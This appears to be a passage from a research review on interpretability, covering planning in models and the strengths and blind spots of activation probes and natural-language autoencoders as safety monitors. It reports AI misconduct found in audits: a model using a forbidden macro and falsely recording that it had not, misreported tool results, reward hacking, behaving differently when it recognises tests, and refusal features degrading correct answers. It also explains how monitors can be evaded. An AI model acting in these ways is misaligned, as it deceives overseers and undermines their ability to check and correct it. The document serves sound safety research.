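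Maar and colleagues also studied how Gemma 2 9B carries the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, attended to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but contributed much to the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. In four couplets, patching these two heads recovered 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the model's choice between two continuations. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turned the information into particular words.

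This may explain an apparent conflict with Ma and Rui, who found that patching MLPs at the newline had no effect in Gemma 3 27B. The MLPs that matter may act later, at the tokens where the model writes the second line. Ma and Rui also measured only the rhyme's sound, which attention heads could copy from the first line. Choosing "rabbit" from the words with that sound takes further computation, which their test would not locate.

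A third replication turned out to measure the choice of the next word rather than planning. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B commit to a rhyme at one token, as Claude does. On one prompt in the Gemma model, injecting a feature for "around" raised the word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when done at the last token of the prompt. The prompt ended "And found a hidden passage", so the rhyme was the next word and there were no words in between for a plan to affect. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin reported that the newline has no causal effect in either model and renamed the location a "commitment site".

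Jacopin also tried to redirect rhymes in the Gemma model with six methods that don't use transcoders, and all six failed. In the first version, Jacopin concluded that transcoders are necessary for observing planning. The July note limits this claim to the six methods tested and cites Maar and colleagues, whose simple difference vectors did change rhymes. The results probably differ because Jacopin intervened just before the rhyme, whereas Maar and colleagues intervened at the end of the earlier line.

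### Does the plan change the words in between?

Hanna and Ameisen began with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. A model is given "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant". In Qwen3 14B, the graph contained features for "accountant" that activated features for saying "an". The smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", the more common article, and only the 14B model reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

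Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Hanna and Ameisen found that the effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features, so most of it went through intermediate steps, as it would if the model were planning, rather than coming directly from a resemblance between the "accountant" features and the output direction for "an".

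A second task tested planning separately from the ability to subtract. When the number of cats drops from two to one, the model should write "there is 1 cat". Small Qwen3 models could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1", so they had not used the answer when choosing the verb.

Couplets require a longer plan, and Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in them. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen3 models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming. To test whether the models had written towards the new rhyme, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention, then had the model complete them while steering it towards that rhyme. Lines written towards the new rhyme should have been easier to finish with it, but the lines written with the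 intervention were almost no easier to finish this way than the others.

The circuit Hanna and Ameisen found works mostly near the end of a couplet's second line, when features for "near the end of a line" cause heads to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Suppressing these features made the models rhyme less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. Redirecting the attention of just five heads lowered the rate less, but still well below its original level. Their account of planning explains better than most why the heads attend where they do, because it identifies features that trigger the attention.

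Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about backward planning, partly because they used a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model restore that word from the rest of the second line. Every model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. When they had steered the second line towards another rhyme, its remaining words made that rhyme more likely instead. For example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

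The test by Maar and colleagues is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, which kept steering the model while it completed both lines and so could hide a modest advantage of one line over the other. But it doesn't show how early the preparation began, since a phrase just before the rhyme, such as "a golden", could account for the result. In Qwen3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that were active before such phrases, including one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Both sets of results fit a model that prepares the last few words of a line and improvises the rest.

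Hanna and Ameisen also tested an earlier claim about longer plans. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B the probes did fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer (F1 is an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1). They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that led to another animal. In every model tested, this produced the other animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. This shows that the probe had not found a plan the model depended on, but it does not exclude a plan spread over several tokens, because information elsewhere in the prompt could have kept the original animal in place.

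### Chess and Sokoban

How much planning researchers find depends partly on how much the task demands. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information about future tokens small trained models hold before they produce any output. On text from an artificial grammar, this information mostly concerned the next few tokens. On path-finding tasks, where a wrong first step can ruin the route, it extended much further ahead. The measurements don't test whether the models use this information.

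Chess allows a causal test of planning with a known answer, because some puzzles have only one good line of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They patched activations and found unusually large effects at the squares where future moves in the best line would end, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which repeats their experiments. They also tested the mechanism by removing attention heads. Future moves therefore influence the current one, as backward planning requires.

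Jenner and colleagues did not work out the full algorithm or test whether Leela compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position. It appears to use similar mechanisms for different future moves.

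A network can also look ahead correctly and then choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines whether look-ahead fails on puzzles whose solutions Leela seems to "forget", or still works but doesn't determine the move. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, finding an active plan would not be enough to predict what a network will do.

Researchers have found planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network updates its internal state repeatedly before and between moves. Jacopin summarises two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues, who identified "path channels" (grids of activations) and then "plan extension kernels" (small sets of weights that update the channels). As the names suggest, the channels hold a route and the kernels lengthen it. The location of planning depends on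 the architecture as well as the task, since this plan is in neither an attention head nor a transformer's residual stream.

Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from Leela, since look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess. But the game experiments show that ordinary training can produce look-ahead and that researchers can detect it when they know what the later steps should be.

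### What written reasoning takes out of the network

Reasoning models write out much of their planning. For example, a model may write that it will check a file, edit it, and then run the tests. People can read this plan, and later tokens can attend to it, so the model doesn't have to keep the whole sequence of steps in its activations. For the written part of a plan, the place to study is the text and the attention heads that attend to it, much as with the sentences that commit a model to deceiving.

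Computation inside the network still determines what the model writes, and the text may not give the real reason. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, in one case, started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written steps made it look as if the model had calculated the answer. Maar and colleagues cite earlier findings that models, including newer reasoning models, often write reasoning that justifies a wrong answer when pushed towards it. The prompt supplied the bias in those experiments, so they are evidence that models can write towards a hidden conclusion, but not that models form long plans of their own without writing them down.

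In experiments on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that models use pre-caching to do useful computation while processing filler tokens. These tokens carry no information themselves, so someone who read only the text would not see that computation.

None of the rhyme studies tested a model while it reasoned at length. Hanna and Ameisen instructed the Qwen3 models not to reason before completing the couplets, so that any plan had to be internal. This suited their question, but the results offer little evidence about how written and internal plans interact. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more internal planning, because a model trained on its own outputs has to deal with the consequences of poor preparation, whereas in ordinary pretraining it always receives the correct next word, even after a bad prediction. None of these experiments has yet compared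 internal planning before and after such training.

### Where the evidence overlaps

The rhyme studies most consistently find information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. Models differ in whether they use the last word or the newline, and a probe can't establish which one a model uses. Attention heads then move the information to later tokens. Researchers have found such heads in Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and removing heads provided part of the evidence for planning in the chess network Leela. MLPs help turn a rhyme into a particular word.

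These findings give the displacement claim some support, because an account of the residual stream at the newline would omit the heads that carry the plan and the features that control when those heads attend. But in every open model Maar and colleagues tested, changing the residual stream at the right token was enough to redirect the rhyme, so this popular site was still a good place to intervene.

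The same heads probably don't handle every plan. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry rhymes contributed little when the model prepared an answer to a question, and a head in layer 39 seemed more important. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different circuits for articles and couplets. A monitor built around the rhyme heads might therefore miss a plan to mislead a user.

Researchers have hardly searched for plans that extend beyond a sentence, or for goals that no single word expresses. They have not systematically explained the attention patterns of the planning heads, or tested whether error nodes hide plans in the poems without recognisable planned words. The largest open model in the rhyme experiments has 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, so we can infer little about current models from the weak planning found in smaller ones. Researchers could study longer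 plans with the method used on Leela. They would give an agent a task with only one good sequence of steps, then test whether changing its representation of a later step changes the first one.

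## Can a safety monitor work without knowing where the computation happens?

A safety monitor can be useful without explaining anything, as long as it raises an alarm when, for instance, a model is deceiving someone or helping with a cyberattack. The strongest reply to the streetlight objection is that a monitor on the residual stream can do this even if the decisive step happens in a head or MLP that nobody has studied, because the result has to pass through the stream.

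### Why one layer is enough in principle

Let $H_\ell = (h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,n})$ be the residual-stream vectors after layer $\ell$ at all $n$ positions in a text. The attention heads and MLP in the next layer have no other input, so $H_{\ell+1} = F_{\ell+1}(H_\ell)$ for some fixed function $F_{\ell+1}$. Applying this repeatedly from layer $L$ to the last layer $N$, and then the unembedding $U$, gives the probabilities for the next token:

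$$p = U\big(F_N(\cdots F_{L+1}(H_L)\cdots)\big) = G_L(H_L)$$

If two texts of the same length lead to the same $H_L$, the model has to make the same prediction for both. Suppose a head in layer 12 computes something that will make the model lie, and a monitor reads the stream after layer 20. Either the head's work has changed at least one of the vectors in $H_{20}$, or it can't affect the prediction. The monitor's designers don't need to know which head was responsible. (The argument fails for architectures that let later layers bypass layer $L$, for example by reusing keys and values from earlier layers.)

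The guarantee covers one prediction at a time. When the model generates another token, the first $L$ layers at the new position read stored keys and values from lower layers at the old positions, and $H_L$ may no longer contain that information. Any of that information the later layers use will be in the new position's vector after layer $L$, so the monitor has to read that vector too. A monitor that reads only the prompt could miss it.

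The argument is also weak because it works just as well for $L=0$. $H_0$ is only the text turned into vectors, yet it determines everything the model computes from that text. A perfect reader who knew the model's weights could therefore predict the lie from the text alone. A middle layer has a practical advantage because the model has already done part of the computation, and the result may be in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

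### What a monitor at one layer can miss

When a monitor reads layer $L$, the later layers have not yet run, so the decisive step may not have happened. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. It answered all of them correctly, but when the prompt suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. In certain attention heads, harm-detection features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side, which kept the heads from attending to the correct answer. Weakening that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. A monitor placed before those heads could detect the harm and refusal features, but the model would not yet have settled on the wrong answer.

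Researchers can partly compensate by estimating what the remaining layers will do. The Jacobian lens computes derivatives that describe how a small change at one layer affects later computation, averages them over many positions, and uses the result to read out concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave noisy readings. The new version more reliably reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it is still a single linear map at each layer, so it can't reproduce a step that depends on how two features interact.

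The layer-cut argument also assumes that the monitor makes good use of every position. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes in this table on short prompts, and tested them on prompts that hid a request in a large amount of computer code:

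| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

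The two linear probes are trained in the same way and applied to the same vectors, and differ only in how they combine the token scores. The long harmless prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a 90-token request has only a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average score, so the signal disappears even though the probe has scored those tokens. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm, and one probe that did so flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

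Information can also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the model represents a claim as true and $-1$ if it represents it as false, and let $u$ be $+1$ if the model asserts the claim and $-1$ if it denies it. The model lies when $s$ and $u$ differ. Suppose each has its own direction in the residual stream and a linear probe gives the score $as + bu + c$. The two kinds of lie score $a-b+c$ and $-a+b+c$, and the two kinds of honest answer score $a+b+c$ and $-a-b+c$. Both pairs add up to $2c$, so no threshold can put both lies above it and both honest answers below it. A small nonlinear probe could compute $su$, which is $-1$ exactly when the model lies. A later layer could also compute $su$, after which a linear probe would work.

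Even when a signal is readable, a probe can learn from its training data to detect something else, as when deception probes learned to detect disobedience. A probe trained to separate cyberattacks from ordinary conversation might similarly detect any talk about computer security, so Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in the training data, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The probe they selected for further tests, which used ten-token windows, still flagged 6.7 per cent of new harmless security questions.

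Finally, training a model against a monitor may move a computation out of the monitor's view.

### Monitors in use

Despite these limits, companies already use probes that read a model's activations. Research by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini to detect misuse. A probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain 8 per cent to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

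The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it can be low even when a monitor misses many attacks. When another model rewrote attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent. All the probes read the same layer, so the results don't show whether another site would have worked better. Harmful requests are also an easier case for the layer-cut argument than deception, because the evidence is in the user's text from the start, whereas a lie depends on what the model does with the text.

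Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used probes to detect models' own misconduct in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying a known solution. Goodfire used simple artificial code examples to find a direction associated with this behaviour, and its probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. It counted reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. Its examples include a model reasoning about hidden tests, so the category is broader than deliberate cheating. The probes still found something useful, though no one had traced the heads and MLPs that produce it.

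Another approach avoids choosing a site. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude answers using the keys and values already in memory, which cover every layer and position. On Claude Fable 5, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But these detection rates are measured against another classifier's judgment, and the method depends on the model reporting honestly. That assumption is reasonable when monitoring for misuse by users, but much weaker when monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself.

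### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which separate activations into features that people can inspect, could improve the detection of harmful intent in users' requests. On unfamiliar kinds of data, probes limited to a few SAE features did clearly worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations. After this and several other disappointing results, including attempts to remove knowledge from a model, the team gave SAEs a lower priority.

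Critics questioned whether this was a fair test, arguing that even a perfect dictionary of features would not necessarily produce a classifier that generalises better, and that SAEs might be better used to let people exclude features they recognise as irrelevant. The DeepMind researchers replied that monitors need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggested the dictionary had failed to isolate the right concept. The reply is persuasive about SAEs as detectors, but it doesn't settle whether they help people discover behaviours they had not thought of, which both sides considered possible.

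In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in open models based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for helping auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A trained probe therefore seems the better choice for a known danger with good labelled data, but its designers have to know what they are looking for, and an auditor often doesn't.

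### Translating activations into text

Several newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and tests it on tasks such as recovering a secret word that the other model has learned to hide. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness among the main problems. They also warn that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and work out its answer from that text. The answer would then reflect what the text implies, which may differ from what the other model had concluded. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that the oracles' stated confidence does not reflect uncertainty in the activations,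 so it doesn't solve these problems.

An oracle may also be unable to describe a concept that an activation represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between representation and description in this way, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A negative answer from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a residual-stream vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second receives only the description and produces a vector $\hat h(z)$. The researchers train both to make $\hat h(z)$ match $h$, and measure success by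 the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variance.

A good score does not make a description true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the measure compares vectors and never checks the claims in the text. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. Such a false detail can still help the second copy produce roughly the right vector, because it points to the right subject. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar result by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates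 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody can directly check whether a description of what the model "thinks" is right.

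NLAs also take too much compute for routine monitoring. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, after an initial stage of supervised training. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so reading every position in a 10,000-token conversation would require generating five million tokens. In practice, auditors have to choose which positions to read, so they again face the problem of where to look.

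### What audits have found inside Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its 2026 pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One question was whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated awareness in more than 5 per cent of responses. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. In a comparison group of 50 coding conversations from ordinary internal use, the NLA flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

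Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the measure rose when they steered the model's activations towards recognising a test, fell when they steered the other way, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something related to awareness, but the percentages are only useful for comparing one test with another. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA found awareness less often than the model's own words revealed it. The 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned the test, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the test.

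In another case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum that equals 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and that it represented something like deception only at the token where it misreported the tool's result. An attribution graph supported the first finding by showing that the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's. A deception detector might have flagged this response, but researchers had to examine the mechanism to find evidence that the model had not planned to deceive the user.

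In a more worrying example, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. Here the model's action supports the descriptions, because the variable made a false claim.

Monitors that read activations may become more important as models' written reasoning reveals less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

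### The model with a hidden objective

An audit is a better test when researchers have planted the answer themselves. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One claimed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that four human teams investigated the model. Three teams found the objective using a mix of behavioural tests, searches of the training data and SAEs. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

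Later experiments with AI agents as auditors made the SAEs' contribution look smaller. Bricken and colleagues found that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA without those documents and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the NLA, the agent could discover the hidden objective without access to the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, a simple text search did well and the NLA added nothing.

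Unlike the SAE, the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. It would also have this advantage in a real audit, where the auditors have the model but don't know its secret.

A small follow-up shows that the choice of position can greatly affect the result. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* found its features by comparing replies in which a model hid its behaviour with replies in which it admitted it. The difference was clear when the analysis used only the assistant's replies, but disappeared when it averaged over the whole conversation.

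The successful NLA also depended on earlier localization work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer just before the middle of the model, where other researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the objective behind them, so an auditor who read only that layer would have missed the objective. This is consistent with the layer-cut argument, because later layers may need only the instruction to add chocolate and not the reason for it.

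## How should researchers decide where to look?

One reader of Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended looking for lost keys under the lamp post first, because any keys there will turn up sooner. Whether this is good advice depends on three quantities that a researcher can at least estimate.

### When to start in the light

Let $p$ be the probability that the target is at a site, $q$ the chance that a search there will detect it if it is, and $c$ the cost of searching. A researcher who searches site A, and then site B if A yields nothing, can expect to spend

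$$c_A + (1-p_Aq_A)\,c_B$$

Searching B first takes an expected effort of $c_B + (1-p_Bq_B)\,c_A$. Subtracting one total from the other shows that starting with A takes less effort when $p_Aq_A/c_A > p_Bq_B/c_B$, so the best next search is the one with the highest $pq/c$.

Suppose an AI agent stops following an instruction partway through a long task. Assume that the fault is in exactly one of three places: the residual stream represents the instruction wrongly, an MLP mishandles it, or attention heads fail to attend to it. The numbers here are invented:

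| | Residual stream | MLPs | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the fault is there ($p$) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of detecting it there ($q$) | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Cost in weeks ($c$) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| $pq/c$ | 0.180 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| Probability after a failed search of the residual stream | 2.4% | 36.6% | 61.0% |
| Probability after attention fails too | 3.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
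| Probability after all three fail | 4.3% | 31.9% | 63.8% |

The researcher should search the residual stream first, even though it is the least likely place. If the search stops at the first success, the best order takes 6.8 weeks on average, compared with 7.3 weeks when attention comes first and the residual stream second.

The lower rows come from Bayes' rule. If a search of site $i$ finds nothing, the new probabilities for that site and for any other site $j$ are

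$$P(i\mid\text{nothing at }i)=\frac{p_i(1-q_i)}{1-p_iq_i},\qquad P(j\mid\text{nothing at }i)=\frac{p_j}{1-p_iq_i}$$

After the first failure, another search of the residual stream has only about a 2 per cent chance of success. A researcher who keeps searching there, with one more probe or a slightly larger dictionary, is looking where it is easiest to look rather than where the answer is likely to be.

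The opposite mistake is to treat a failed search as proof of absence. Attention is still the most likely place for the fault after all three searches have failed, because a search that detects only 40 per cent of faults can't rule much out. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge and found that most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A poor score on a test of that knowledge therefore did not show that it was gone.

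The calculation has weaknesses. The values of $p$ are guesses, a fault may involve several sites at once, and repeating a search with the same tool may fail for the same reason as before. It also treats search times as fixed, although researchers can build better tools. Suppose a tool that takes 20 weeks to build would cut an attention search from four weeks to one. The average project would then take 4.3 weeks instead of 6.8, so by the ninth project the tool would have saved more time than it took to build. Building it might therefore be worthwhile for a whole field, though not for any single project.

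### Judging research by proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now asks researchers to start from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on a current model whose solution would count as progress towards that goal.

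The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. DeepMind's team notes that the vector could have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that this happened.

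The researchers got a useful answer without knowing which components recognised the tests, which is a good argument for starting with simple tools. DeepMind's team also regrets measuring its progress on sparse autoencoders in 2024 by reconstruction error and sparsity, because nobody knew how to tell from those numbers what the autoencoders could do.

For exploratory work, the team recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task to confirm any insight. The limit stops people from pursuing a bad idea for months, but it also favours sites with ready-made tools. In the example above, only the search of the residual stream would fit into two weeks. The team allows more time for research with slower feedback, and says researchers can deliberately extend the limit.

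DeepMind's team is also open about focusing on what is easier to interpret. It thinks networks have a legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that the field's successes have come from the legible part. It accepts strategies that ignore the rest or put limits on its effects. This approach is reasonable for explaining the main causes of a behaviour, but riskier for showing that a model has no hidden plan.

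Some researchers object that nobody can plan important discoveries this way. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when artisans ground fine glass into spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope that could show the Senate distant ships, then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use. A reader replied that Galileo wasn't idly curious but hoped to learn about the great questions of his time, and Bau agreed. With that correction, the story supports pursuing an important question even without an application in view.

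In interpretability, for example, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argues that too many already do because they find such work the most appealing.

### Is complete understanding worth attempting?

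In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal that DeepMind's team abandoned. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, compares testing one hypothesis at a time to finding a software bug by adding print statements. Each experiment gives a little information, which may be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer can suddenly see many wrong assumptions, including some they didn't know they were making. Such assumptions determine the values of $p$ in the search calculation, so a researcher who badly misjudges those values will search in the wrong order even if they do the arithmetic carefully.

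Gao also argues that if people know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails. And he argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured, though critics say it can't. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with values simulated from their written explanations, and check whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to improve.

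Researchers have made some progress on weaker tests. The 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name contained more than two dozen whole attention heads and did not cover the MLPs. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, where a channel is one of the 64 dimensions of a head. However, they train models from scratch to have sparse connections, so the circuits don't explain any model that people already use. Gao expects researchers can extend the method to existing models.

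A critic in the comments thinks complete understanding is unattainable because no person could track all the detail in a large model. Even answering one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. The critic had once hoped that partial explanations would be much more reliable than pragmatic methods, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. This is a strong objection to promising certainty, and it applies equally to anyone who searches a few convenient parts of a model and concludes that the model is safe.

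Another reader defended ambitious work by pointing to a risk in optimising models against pragmatic signals. Optimising a model against a deception probe, for instance, encourages it to hide its deception from the probe. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the deception instead, and might be harder for a model to evade. Nobody has yet shown this on a large model, so for now the argument justifies keeping some people working on the problem, but not relying on their success.

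### Can a proxy task become a streetlight?

Proxy tasks may shift the streetlight problem from where researchers look to which questions they ask. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that research is judged both by how well it helps people understand a model and by how much it improves a chosen measure, and that the second standard tends to replace the first. Methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than methods that don't, but have to beat them on the same measure. Researchers then continue whatever work did well on the measure, even if people learned more about the model from other work.

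The essay's main example is natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. It points out that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that an NLA may describe something the activation doesn't contain. The essay concludes that NLAs fail as explanations and may fail as safety tools. The second conclusion is too pessimistic, because in the audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLAs helped AI agents find a planted objective.

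DeepMind's team would also reply that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a hidden goal or predict an intervention's effect. Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a broader standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They ask whether an insight enables concrete decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. By that standard, a negative result could count as progress if it led a developer to move a monitor to a different layer.

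Even so, the essay identifies a real danger. DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. The team also recommends postponing some problems that have no good proxy task. One is detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words, which the team considers extremely important but hard to study before anyone knows what such models will look like. Postponing these problems may be the best choice on a limited budget, but if researchers report only their results on proxy tasks, it will be easy to forget the problems they postponed.

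### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these interact. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the ambition as an MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

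The best reason for the change is that there are now real incidents to explain. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators start with a specific action in a transcript and need to know what influenced the model's decision to take it. This makes a streetlight effect less likely than in research that starts with a tool and then looks for something to explain.

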